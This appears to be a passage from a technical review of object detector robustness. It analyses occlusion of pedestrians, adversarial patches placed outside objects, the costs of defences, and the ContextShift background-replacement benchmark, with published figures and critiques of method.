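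The study does not break down the inside share or the missed detections by class, either in the main results or in the appendices. The cat, the cake and the clock are single examples, so the study cannot rank classes by how much they rely on context or how easily the detector misses them. Much of this breakdown would only require regrouping existing results, since every detection already has a label. With 5,437 photographs and 80 classes, YOLOv11 has an average of 68 sets per class. That is enough for a first comparison of common classes, but probably not of rare ones. The comparison should match objects by confidence as well as size.

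## People who are partly hidden

In the class-average map for YOLOv3, importance for people was highest on the upper body. If the detector depends heavily on the upper body, hiding it should cause more missed detections than hiding an equally large area of the legs. This test matters for road safety because when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, the camera can often see their head and chest but not their legs.

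The map supports this prediction only roughly. COCO's boxes enclose the visible part of a person, and the averaging scaled all the boxes to the same size. The lower half of a box contains the legs of someone standing in full view, but the chest of someone sitting behind a table. The hot upper part of the average therefore mixes heads, shoulders and chests.

### How much of the person is hidden

The threshold for calling a person heavily hidden varies between datasets of street scenes, from more than 80% out of view in EuroCity Persons, which was collected in Europe, to 35% or more in CityPersons. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) replaces such estimates with a calculation. One program locates 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders and knees, and another outlines the person's visible pixels. The method uses both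 results to determine which body parts are in view, then adds up a fixed share of the body's area for each. The head counts for 9%, each arm for 9%, and the upper torso, the lower torso and each leg for 18%. These shares are adapted from a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. If a car hides a pedestrian's legs and lower torso, the head, arms and upper torso are still visible. They add up to 9 + 18 + 18 = 45%, so the person is 55% hidden.

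Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, applied this measure to 820 people in 724 images, with at least 55 people in each range from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden. Some people were partly hidden in the original photographs, and the researchers pasted objects over others. They tested seven detectors trained on COCO. The detectors generally began to find markedly fewer people once more than half of the body was hidden. For RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, the fall began at about 30%.

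SSD and its lighter version, SSDlite, found the most people at high levels of occlusion, but also produced about 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN. In one example, SSD found a partly hidden person with a confidence of 22%, and Faster R-CNN found the same person with 88%. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, SSD would have missed this person.

Detectors built specially for pedestrians also do much worse on hidden people. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* lists the results of several on CityPersons. They missed 5.8% to 7.3% of people who were at least 90% visible, 8.0% to 13.4% of those who were 65% to 90% visible, and 32.6% to 53.3% of those who were less visible than that. (Each figure averages the miss rate over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detections per image.)

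*Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a newer test on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, in which the detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away, at an average of 16.9 metres compared with 13.2, so they appeared about a fifth smaller, which may explain some of the additional misses.

None of these figures is broken down by body part, but Gilroy and colleagues compared 568 people whose heads were visible with 252 whose heads were hidden, using Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. Detection declined in both groups as more of the body was hidden, and they conclude that the detectors are not biased towards heads. However, detection rates could decline in both groups and still be far lower in one than in the other. Judging whether the head matters would require comparing the two groups at the same level of occlusion, and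 each level contains few people once it is split by head visibility.

### Which part is hidden

The largest study of individual body parts, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), appears to contradict the prediction. It used 34,720 EuroCity Persons images with labels for 17 points on each body, including whether each point was hidden. It tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians taller than 60 pixels. Five were built for pedestrians and trained on CityPersons. The other three were a small and a large YOLOv12 trained on COCO, and the small one after further training on CityPersons.

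For each point, they subtracted the miss rate for people with that point visible from the miss rate for people with it hidden. The table gives some of these differences in percentage points, at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate of the eight detectors.

| Hidden point | Average of eight detectors | YOLOv12-X (large version) | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
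| Left ankle | 22.7 | 32.9 | 6.4 |
| Left hip | 17.9 | 25.5 | 5.7 |
| Left elbow | 12.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 |
| Left shoulder | 12.6 | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| Left eye | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Miss rate for all people | 22.5% | 18.9% | 5.6% |

The average difference was 21.1 for points on the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Leaving out people shorter than 110 pixels changed little. The differences are large compared with the overall miss rates. On average, 39% of the labelled points were hidden. If this was also true of left ankles, YOLOv12-X missed about 6% of people whose left ankle was visible and 39% of those whose left ankle was hidden.

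However, the study did not compare hidden areas of equal size. A parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee as well, and often the hips, so a large part of the body is probably hidden in people with hidden ankles. A wrist may be hidden only because the person has a hand in a pocket.

The figure for the head is even harder to interpret, because a point also counted as hidden when the person's own body covered it. About 30% of the pedestrians faced away from the camera, which hides the eyes and nose but leaves the back of the head in view. The detectors found these people more reliably than people facing the camera. We can therefore learn little from the 4.7 points about how well the detectors find someone whose whole head is behind a tree.

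The way testers score boxes may also exaggerate the effect of hidden legs. The EuroCity annotators estimated the full extent of each hidden person, but a detector trained on COCO has learned to box only the visible part. Suppose a pedestrian's full box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a car hides the lower 55 pixels. A detector that boxes the visible part perfectly gets an IoU of 45 / 100 = 0.45, which counts as a miss. If a sign hides only the top 13 pixels, the IoU is 0.87 and the detection counts as correct. Some of YOLOv12's misses may therefore be people it had found. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the five pedestrian detectors had learned to box the full body and still did 6.4 to 31.8 points worse when ankles were hidden.

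A separate result suggests that the legs do matter. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that people with straight legs close together had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people with legs apart or bent, and for YOLOv12-X the difference was 12.1 points. Hidden legs may have affected this comparison, even though it does not directly depend on hiding anything, because the annotators also marked hidden joints and may have placed unseen legs in a straight line.

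### Three explanations and the controls they need

A detector may miss more people when their legs are hidden because it relies on legs to recognize people, because fewer pixels of the person are visible, or because such people were rare in the training data. Each cause needs a different fix, and the miss rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

The body part that a detector relies on to find people is easiest to identify when the designers chose it. *Human3R* (2025) presents a system that reconstructs people in three dimensions and finds each person by the head. The system sometimes misses people whose heads are out of view, although it can still find them if the neck, chest or back is visible. The designers of an ordinary detector do not choose such a part, so a tester has to find out whether the detector relies on one.

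The most important control is to cover an equal area elsewhere on the body. Gilroy and colleagues assign 36% of the body to the two legs and another 36% to the upper torso and both arms together. A tester could take 1,000 pedestrians whom the detector finds in full view and make two copies of each image, one with the legs covered and one with the upper torso and arms covered. If the detector misses 150 people with covered legs and 240 with covered upper torsos and arms, the number of remaining pixels cannot explain the difference of 9 percentage points, because it is the same in both sets. If the detector misses about 200 in each set, the amount hidden matters more than which part is hidden.

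Three details could spoil this comparison:

- The shares are averages, and an arm held in front of the chest overlaps it, so the tester should count the covered pixels in each image.
- The cover itself may disturb the detector. A third copy, with a cover of the same size beside the person, would measure this.
- Covering the legs shortens the visible body more than covering the chest does. The tester should therefore accept any "person" box that fits either the visible part or the full body.

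Computer-generated scenes let researchers hide people behind realistic walls and cars without changing anything else. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) describes a related test with 968 generated people, matched across five versions of the same scenes. Replacing the human figures with new ones in the same standing pose raised the detection rate by about 17 percentage points, so the later comparisons kept the same figures and varied their pose. These comparisons did not fully isolate the effect of pose, because a crouching figure was also shorter in the image and showed a different amount of the body. A test of hidden legs would need to keep the figure, its pose and its position the same.

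Rarity in training is a weak explanation for why hidden legs lead to more misses than hidden upper bodies. An analysis of the Caltech street dataset, which Gilroy and colleagues cite, found that the lower part of a pedestrian is hidden much more often than the top. If the training images were similar, they showed hidden legs more often than hidden upper bodies, so rarity should have caused more misses for hidden upper bodies. Rarity could still explain part of the gap between partly hidden and fully visible people.

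The proper way to test whether rarity explains the gap is to train the same detector again with more hidden people and see whether the gap shrinks. The further training of YOLOv12-S on CityPersons is a rough version of this test. It reduced the difference in miss rate between people with the left ankle hidden and the others from 32.7 to 20.9 points, but the overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. If 39% of left ankles were hidden, the miss rate fell from about 40% to 36% for people with the ankle hidden and rose from about 7% to 15% for the others, so most of the narrowing came from the detector doing worse on the easier people.

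Lower confidence scores probably explain some of this, since the retrained detector missed fewer people when the confidence threshold was zero. The training also taught it to draw boxes around the full body, so the change cannot be attributed to better detection of partly hidden people.

In crowds, a detector can also miss people for a reason unrelated to the three explanations. When one pedestrian stands in front of another, their boxes overlap heavily, and non-maximum suppression may discard the box of the person behind. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* uses outlines of people and objects to separate people hidden by other people from those hidden by things such as cars and signs. People hidden by things would allow a cleaner test of whether a detector relies on body parts.

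### Maps and hidden people on the same detector

No published study appears to compare a detector's explanation maps with the misses that result from covering different body parts, so the prediction about upper bodies is untested in this way. The upper-body map comes from YOLOv3 and the results for hidden joints come from other detectors, so both could be right.

Some researchers have examined maps of partly hidden people without varying which part is hidden. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) compares maps of internal activity in a new pedestrian detector and a baseline. In crowds, the baseline's activity merged neighbouring people into one diffuse patch, and it was weak or absent for some people behind obstacles. The new detector responded to each person separately and missed fewer people. The maps are selected examples, and they suggest where the baseline's response failed but not which part of the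 body it needed to see.

In *DiL*, Giloni, Hofman and colleagues made saliency maps for 100 artificial images of partly hidden objects from 28 COCO classes. They chose very difficult images, on which detectors had error rates of 77% to 97%, so these images cannot show how often partial hiding causes a miss.

Their work does include a control that measures how often covering part of an object is enough to make a detector fail. They placed adversarial patches, small image areas whose pixels had been optimised to make a detector fail, on objects in COCO photographs. A patch designed for one-stage detectors made them fail in 85% of the scenes, while a patch of random noise in the same place made them fail in 28%. For two-stage detectors and the patch designed for them, the figures were 85% and 20%. Covering part of the object therefore accounts for at most a third of the failures, and the optimised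 pattern accounts for the rest.

### Are the salient places the weak ones?

The prediction about upper bodies would be more plausible if important regions were generally the weak ones. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) studied where a patch does the most damage. It tested image classifiers rather than object detectors, so its results concern wrong labels, not missed objects.

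Kimhi and colleagues built their benchmark, PatchMap, from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. They scaled each image to 224 × 224 pixels, pasted each of ten ready-made adversarial patches onto it at three sizes and at positions two pixels apart, and recorded how ResNet-50 labelled each result. The first version appears to cover only a small part of the full grid, although they call the benchmark spatially exhaustive. They report about 110 million runs, while every combination of image, patch, size and position would take about 19 billion.

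A patch of 50 × 50 pixels, optimised to look like a plate to the classifier, caused an error in at least one position on 84% of the images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. When shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, about 0.2% of the image, it still caused errors in 69% of them.

Kimhi and colleagues then used a segmentation program, which estimates whether each pixel belongs to an object, to place the patch where it covered the most object pixels. With the large plate patch, this fooled ResNet-50 on 46% of the images, compared with 39% for a random position and 84% for the best position. Knowing where the object was helped a little. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the best of many attempts will nearly always beat a single one. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of positions on and off the object.

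"Salient" here means that the segmentation program gave a high probability that an object was present, not that an explanation map had high values there. The program was trained only on the classes of PASCAL VOC, so it may have labelled many ImageNet objects as background. In the published examples, most of the weakest positions were on the object, but much of the object was not especially weak. A face and a sleeve would both count as salient, although covering one might matter far more than covering the other.

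Kimhi and colleagues ask how weakness varies between classes but report no results by class. PatchMap therefore cannot show whether any class has a particularly weak part.

### The role of object size

An older study of object detectors, *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), does give results by class, and they depend strongly on size. Its defence runs a second network beside an ordinary detector and raises an alert if the second network finds evidence of an object where the detector has no box. For some objects, Xiang and Mittal could prove that no single patch of 32 × 32 pixels, whatever its pattern, would stop the system from either finding part of the object or raising an alert.

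The proof works because each feature in the second network depends on a region of only 33 × 33 pixels. The features are about 8 pixels apart, so the patch can affect at most

(32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8

of them in each direction. An object 64 pixels wide has about 8 features across, and the patch may spoil them all. A dog 320 pixels wide has about 40, and most of them remain intact.

Xiang and Mittal compared all 20 PASCAL VOC classes for patches placed close to the object. The share of objects with a guarantee was highly correlated with the average object size in each class. It was about 60% for dogs, compared with 19% to 21% over all classes, depending on the detector. For patches on top of the object, the share over all classes was about 8%.

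These percentages measure what the defence can guarantee, not how often an unprotected detector misses a dog or a person. As with the saliency maps, the differences between classes may be partly due to object size.

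## Patches that hide one class without touching the object

The adversarial patches that Giloni and colleagues placed on objects also hid some of the objects' pixels, which explained part of the failures. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) ruled this explanation out in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* by pasting the patch into a corner of the photograph, where it touched no object of the class under attack. YOLOv2, an early one-stage detector, still failed to detect many objects of that class. Since the objects' own pixels were unchanged, the patch must have acted through the context.

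### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, scaled to 416 × 416 pixels. The patch was 100 × 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the picture, and was always near the top-left corner. For each of the 20 classes, they kept only the photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. This left, for example, 148 of 259 photographs with trains and 1,286 of 2,097 with people. It also excluded many photographs in which the object fills the frame, so the results apply mainly to smaller objects and to objects away from the corner.

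They tested two kinds of patch, one optimised for a single photograph and the other a single pattern for a whole class. They optimised the class pattern on half of that class's photographs and tested it on the other half. Both kinds were designed to lower the estimated probability of the chosen class without changing the objectness score.

A patch can also lower AP without hiding anything if the detector draws many false boxes on the patch. Saha and colleagues therefore excluded false detections at the patch from the score. The table gives the results for patches made for a single photograph, with three harmless patches for comparison.

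| Patch in the corner | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 76.04 |
| Plain white | 76.33 |
| Random noise | 76.20 |
| Ordinary object, out of context | 75.93 |
| Optimised pattern | 55.42 |

The harmless patches changed no class's score by more than 1.6 points, so the damage came from the particular pattern, not from hiding the corner or putting something odd there. Size also mattered, as an optimised patch of 75 × 75 pixels lowered mAP to 66.79 and one of 50 × 50 pixels lowered it only to 73.77.

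The loss of about 20 points in AP could greatly understate the share of objects missed at a realistic confidence threshold, because Saha and colleagues counted detections with a confidence as low as 0.005. If the patch cuts a pedestrian's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, the pedestrian still counts as found in this evaluation, only lower in the ranking. A car that ignores detections below 0.5 would miss the same pedestrian.

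Saha and colleagues describe the patches as hiding one class without influencing the others. Their example pictures are consistent with this, but their tables include scores only for the attacked class, so it is uncertain how selective the patches are.

### Which classes lost most

The losses varied enormously between classes. The table shows the drop in AP, in points, for a selection of them.

| Class | One patch per photograph | One patch per class |
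|---|---|---|
| Train | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| Aeroplane | 34.2 | 49.6 |
| Bird | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Car | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| Person | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Bottle | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| Dining table | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 20.6 | 20.6 |

A shared patch reduced detection of trains and aeroplanes more than patches made for each photograph did. This is surprising, because a patch that has to work on only one photograph should do at least as well. However, the two columns come from different sets of photographs. The search for each single-photograph patch also stopped after a fixed number of steps, and a longer search might have increased the losses.

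Some of the samples are also small. The second column is based on 68 test photographs for aeroplanes and 74 for trains, compared with 643 for people. So the ranking of aeroplanes against trains means little, but the 49-point gap between aeroplanes and dining tables is too large to be explained by sample size.

Scenery does not seem to fully explain the gap. Aeroplanes, trains and birds usually appear outdoors against sky, tracks or trees, while dining tables and bottles stand in cluttered rooms where other objects might weaken the patch's effect. But cats and televisions are also mostly indoors, and they lost 36.2 and 28.6 points with one patch per class. Object size and distance from the corner also differ between classes, and the study did not control for either.

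### Cars and people in driving images

Saha and colleagues repeated the test with one patch per class on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. They cropped a square from the middle of each frame and again put the patch at the top left, where cars and people rarely appear. AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

The person class lost 17.5 points here, compared with 10.2 on PASCAL VOC. The detector was still the one trained on PASCAL VOC, so driving scenes were unfamiliar to it, which may have made its detections easier to suppress. A detector trained on street scenes might lose fewer points. The test does show that the effect extends beyond the kind of photograph the detector was trained on.

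The researchers pasted the patches into digital images, so the experiment does not show that a car on the road has this vulnerability. The researchers suggest that an attacker could put a printed patch on a wall, a bumper or a billboard. But to fill the same share of the image at a distance of 10 metres, the patch would have to be about 2.8 metres wide and high for a camera with a 60-degree field of view. It would also grow and move across the image as the car approached, whereas the tested patch stayed in one place at one size.

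### DetGrad-CAM, a map for one detection

To see how much context YOLOv2 used, Saha and colleagues changed Grad-CAM, the gradient method made for classifiers, into a version for detectors called DetGrad-CAM. Let y be the detector's confidence in the class of one detection, and let A<sub>ijk</sub> be the value of feature map k at position (i, j). The heat at that position is

G<sub>ij</sub> = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> (∂y/∂A<sub>ijk</sub>) × A<sub>ijk</sub>)

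The formula multiplies each value by its gradient, as the later ODAM method of Zhao and Chan does, but without ODAM's smoothing.

Grad-CAM fails for detectors because it averages the gradient across positions. Suppose a photograph shows two boats, and one feature map responds to hulls with a value of 3 at each boat. For the detection of the right-hand boat, the gradient is 0.4 at that boat and 0 at the other. If these are the only two positions, the average is 0.2, and Grad-CAM gives both boats a heat of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. DetGrad-CAM uses the gradient at each position, so it gives the left boat 0 × 3 = 0 and the right boat 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. In one published example, Grad-CAM highlighted all three boats in a picture when only the detection of the right-hand boat was being explained.

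### Training the detector to use less context

The same gradients can serve as a training signal. Saha and colleagues added a penalty to YOLOv2's training that discourages influence from outside the detected box. For each position, they first add up the size of the gradients over all feature maps, ignoring their signs, and then divide by the total:

β<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> |∂y/∂A<sub>ijk</sub>|

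β̂<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>ij</sub> β<sub>ij</sub>

The values β̂ add up to 1, so each is a position's share of the total influence on the detection. The penalty is the negative sum of the shares inside the box B:

L = −Σ<sub>(i,j) in B</sub> β̂<sub>ij</sub>

If 60% of the influence comes from inside the box, L is −0.6. Training minimizes L, which pushes this share towards 100%. The permitted area is the object's own box, so it is larger for a bus than for a bottle. The calculation uses the detected box rather than the true one, so it also works on photographs without labels.

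The penalty has two weaknesses. It applies to a middle layer of the network, where each value contains information from a wide area of the photograph, so some context can enter before that layer. It also relies on gradients, which describe how the detector responds to tiny changes, while an adversarial patch makes a large change. A detector could therefore incur a small penalty and still react strongly to a patch in the corner.

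### What the defences cost

Saha and colleagues compared this penalty with several other ways of training the detector, using one patch per class.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Penalty at a middle layer | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Penalty at the input pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |
| Training with objects pasted into other scenes | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
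| Narrowed network | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |
| Training on patched images, shorter search | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |
| Training on patched images, longer search | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.5 |

The penalty at a middle layer removed almost half of the loss and lowered the score on clean photographs by less than one point. The researchers made new patches to attack the penalised detector, so its advantage does not come from facing patches designed for a different network. Applying the penalty to the input pixels gave worse results on both clean and attacked photographs, even though it would seem to close the first loophole.

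The narrowed network was the only one in which the patch had no effect on mAP. Saha and colleagues had replaced every filter in its later layers with one that covers a single position, so information could no longer spread across the picture in those layers. This result is the study's best evidence that the patch's signal reaches the object through a wide receptive field.

Giving up context may explain only part of the 17-point drop on clean photographs, because the smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity and stop it from seeing large objects whole. AP fell by 33.9 points for sofas and 33.1 for trains, but by only 6.2 for bottles and 5.5 for cars. If missing context were the main cause, one would expect small objects such as bottles to suffer most, since Faster R-CNN did badly on bottles when Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out the background. The trade-off between accuracy and safety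 from such patches is therefore probably smaller than the narrowed network's results suggest.

Pasting training objects into other scenes separates them from the objects they usually appear with, without changing the network's structure. The attack then lowered mAP by only 5.3 points, but this training also lowered mAP on clean photographs by 11 points, with drops of 20.4 points for chairs and 17.9 for potted plants. Some of this loss may come from the pasted objects looking artificial, although the researchers blurred their edges.

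The comparison looks different for people, the class that matters most on the road:

| Detector | Clean AP for people | Attacked AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 75.4 | 65.2 |
| Penalty at a middle layer | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Objects pasted into other scenes | 66.0 | 64.3 |
| Narrowed network | 66.0 | 65.9 |

All four detectors score within three points of each other under attack, but two of them lose more than nine points on ordinary photographs, which would be nearly all of what they process in use. Based on these figures, only the middle-layer penalty is worth considering for detecting people, and its benefit is about two points.

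Filtering images before detection helps much less when the attacker knows about the filter. A separate network recognised 98% of the patched images, but when Saha and colleagues optimised the patches to fool this network as well, it recognised fewer than 6%, and the detector's mAP still fell to 57.66. Blurring the images raised the attacked mAP from 56.24 to 71.53, but patches designed to account for the blur lowered it to 53.25. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding for newer defences against patches placed on people. The best defence raised the average AP for people from 30.7 to 76.5 across 11 detectors, but attacks tailored to a defence could bypass much of its protection.

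### Does more context in the map mean a larger loss?

The three harmless patches suggest that the corner result would be hard to predict from an explanation map. Covering the corner with white changed almost nothing, so a D-RISE map would probably show low saliency there, and a search for a minimal sufficient pixel set would probably leave the corner out. A tester who relied on these methods would conclude that the corner is irrelevant, which would be correct for ordinary photographs. But an optimised patch can act through the same pathways in the detector much more strongly than anything that normally appears in the corner.

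This also means that the patch is weak evidence about how the detector uses real surroundings. YOLOv2 may have learned to associate rails with trains, and the patch may imitate a scene in which trains do not occur. Alternatively, the patch may produce extreme values that spread through the network, without resembling any scene. The results from the narrowed network are consistent with both explanations. Training with pasted objects slightly supports the first, because it weakened the attack without changing the network's structure. However, that detector was less accurate to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

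If learned context were the main route, the patch should most impair detection of the classes that depend most on context. Saha and colleagues show only example DetGrad-CAM maps, in which the penalised detector has less heat outside the object than ordinary YOLOv2. They do not measure the heat outside the box for each class, so this prediction cannot be tested from their maps.

Their other results include the clean AP that each class loses when training removes its usual surroundings, which suggests roughly how much the detector had depended on them. Across all 20 classes, this loss has almost no rank correlation with the AP lost to the patch (about −0.06, calculated from the published scores). Chairs lost the most clean AP, 20.4 points, but only 6.6 points to the patch. Aeroplanes lost no clean AP, but they lost 49.6 points to the patch, more than any other class.

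The test is crude because pasting may harm some classes for reasons unrelated to context, and several classes have few photographs. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a class is an easy target for patches if its saliency map highlights a lot of context. A better test would measure the share of heat outside the box on clean photographs and compare it with the patch loss, among objects of similar size and distance from the corner.

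### Later detectors and printed patterns

*ObjectSeeker* (2022), which presents a defence with provable guarantees, separates patches far from the object, close to it and on top of it, because an attacker needs different access for each. Most of the newer work on context uses patterns close to the object. Attacking from there is easier than from a distant corner, at least in aerial images, where *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) reports that larger and closer patterns have stronger effects. Defences against distant patches are correspondingly easier to guarantee. Xiang and Mittal could certify 28.6% of PASCAL VOC objects against a distant patch, compared with about a fifth against a close one, if the underlying detector made no errors on clean images.

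In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) tested the largest range of detectors, 19 in total. They replaced the entire background of COCO photographs with an optimised pattern and left the objects untouched. The table shows the mAP of three of these detectors.

| Detector | Original background | Random noise | Pattern optimised for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 |
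| Cascade R-CNN | 0.594 | 0.480 | 0.385 |
| RetinaNet | 0.556 | 0.454 | 0.368 |

Noise alone accounts for about a fifth of YOLOv5x's loss, but more than half of the loss in the other two detectors. Noise in a corner had not affected YOLOv2, but here the noise also removed all of the useful surroundings. Patterns optimised for other detectors lowered YOLOv5x's score only to between 0.479 and 0.565, so most of the damage depended on access to YOLOv5x itself. Lian and colleagues noticed that objects among other objects, such as items on a table, tended to still be detected, which might help explain why the corner patch affected chairs and dining tables so little.

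Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, suggest that two-stage detectors resist local changes better partly because their features have a smaller receptive field. Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector, lost less than YOLOv5x. But so did RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, so the number of stages cannot be the whole reason.

Patterns beside the object also work outside digital images. In *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) placed a pattern next to stop signs without covering them. In the attack's best cases, YOLOv3 failed to find the sign in 66.6% of 500 test images and YOLOv5 in 58.6%. These figures include any signs the detectors would have missed without the pattern. In a driving simulator, YOLOv3 lost the sign for 59% of a nine-second approach with the pattern, but never without it. A printed version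 also lowered a detector's confidence in the real world, but its effect was unstable at long distances and disappeared at viewing angles of about 50 degrees.

Printing can change which patch placement works best. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns on a car's roof with strips laid around the car, using a YOLOv3 detector trained on views from above. In digital images, the strips worked best, reducing the objectness score by up to 85.5%. In the physical test, the roof pattern did better because it stayed visible. Digital tests alone may therefore exaggerate the danger from patches placed around an object.

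In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) attacked two somewhat newer detectors, YOLOv7 and YOLOv8. They put patches directly under traffic lights, outside the bounding box, mainly to make the detectors classify a red light as green. The patches worked on four datasets, with YOLOv8 slightly more resistant, although the researchers seem to have judged success largely by looking at the images. In a test area, a printed patch sometimes caused their automated car to keep its speed at a red light.

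The complete system was still much harder to fool than a detector alone because it compared detections over time and with a map of known traffic lights. If a light disappeared, the system reported an unknown state. When several lights applied to the same lane, attacking one had no effect. A stored map can't protect pedestrians in this way because their positions can't be known in advance.

It is unclear whether transformer detectors are safer. *DisPatch* (2025) found DETR, an early transformer detector, more robust to three patch attacks than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. But in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the later Deformable DETR was the weakest of the 11 detectors. With no defense, its AP for people was 4.6, compared with 21.7 for YOLOv2 and 65.1 for YOLOv7. A newer design is therefore not necessarily more robust. The patches in that benchmark lay on the person, so the scores are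 weak evidence about patches that act through context.

Since 2019, the attacks have mainly become more realistic. Researchers have printed the patterns, filmed them from moving cars and tested them against a complete driving system. They have also shown that patterns outside the box can still disturb detectors as recent as YOLOv8. The evidence for differences between classes is much older, because the figures for trains, people and dining tables come from YOLOv2 and a patch in one corner. Repeating that test on YOLOv12 or RT-DETR, with the same harmless patches as controls, would show whether the differences come from the classes themselves or only from YOLOv2.

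## Objects moved to other backgrounds

Nearly all detectors will be given images of familiar objects in unfamiliar places, such as a couch on a pavement or a sheep in a car park, while most will never be given images of a printed patch. In June 2026, Zlotnikov and colleagues built ContextShift, a benchmark that keeps the object and replaces its surroundings. They tested Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLO26M, and three transformer detectors: Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR. They counted an object as found if a box with a confidence of at least 0.25 matched it at an IoU of 0.5.

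### Four kinds of background

The objects come from 4,952 COCO photographs. COCO includes an outline of every object, so a program can cut the object out and put it on another background. Zlotnikov and colleagues used three kinds of artificial background: a plain colour, a smooth gradient, and low-frequency noise, which consists of broad, soft blotches. They also used natural backgrounds from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories.

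They used only scene photographs without detectable objects, so any detection could be attributed to the pasted object. For the main test, they took 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, and pasted each object onto 30 natural backgrounds, producing 32,370 test images.

### Scoring how well a class fits a scene

To choose the backgrounds, they needed a number for how typical a scene is for a class. They used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Gairola and colleagues had applied to pairs of object classes. Here it compares a class o with a scene category s:

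NPMI(o, s) = [log<sub>2</sub> P(o, s) − log<sub>2</sub>(P(o) P(s))] / −log<sub>2</sub> P(o, s)

A score of 0 again means that the two occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative score means less often.

Suppose 10% of photographs contain a car, 2% show a beach, and 0.1% show a car on a beach. If cars and beaches occurred independently, 0.2% would show both, so the pair occurs half as often as expected. The score is log 0.5 / log 1000, or −0.10, so even a score slightly below zero can mean a fairly unusual combination. In the benchmark, pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with the inside of a pub, and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

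Nobody had labelled the objects in Places365, so Zlotnikov and colleagues ran another detector, YOLO-World, on all of its photographs. If YOLO-World finds pizzas more easily in pizzerias, the scores exaggerate how typical pizzas are of pizzerias. Scores calculated from each of the five tested detectors correlated with the YOLO-World scores at 0.68 to 0.78, which shows that the scores don't depend much on the choice of detector. However, all of the detectors could share a bias.

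### More missed objects and fewer false detections

All five detectors missed many more objects on natural backgrounds. The last column of the table shows what each increase would mean for a detector that originally missed 10 objects in 100 photographs.

| Detector | Missed detections | False detections | AP | 10 misses become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | −60.8% | −19% | 19.0 |
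| D-FINE | +151.5% | −33.2% | −13% | 25.2 |
| YOLO26M | +158.6% | −47.8% | −7% | 25.9 |
| RF-DETR | +183.9% | −53.2% | −22% | 28.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | −41.8% | −11% | 32.7 |

With one object per photograph, a detector with 32.7 misses per 100 photographs finds 67.3% of the objects instead of 90%. Each percentage increase is relative to that detector's own starting rate, so the increases do not rank the detectors by how many objects they miss. A detector that goes from 20 misses to 38 has an increase of only 90%, but it still misses more objects than one that goes from 10 to 32.7.

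The fall in false detections is less informative. An ordinary photograph contains things that a detector can misclassify, as well as real objects that the annotators did not label. The new backgrounds contained no detectable objects, so there was less to trigger a false detection. The lower total number of boxes is less informative for the same reason, although Zlotnikov and colleagues treat it as another sign that context suppresses detection.

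The increase in misses also depends on how the results are averaged over backgrounds. The figures above give equal weight to equal intervals of the NPMI scale, however few images fall in each. In a related analysis, the most typical fifth of the pairings covered scores from 0.04 to 0.74, about 61% of the whole range. Extreme pairings therefore count for much more than they would if the backgrounds were chosen at random.

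One control experiment gives a better idea of the effect of a random background. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the backgrounds by how similarly the class and scene names are spelled, which has nothing to do with how the objects or scenes look. Misses still rose by 40.0% for Deformable DETR and 125.8% for Faster R-CNN, with the other detectors in between, which is a smaller but still large effect.

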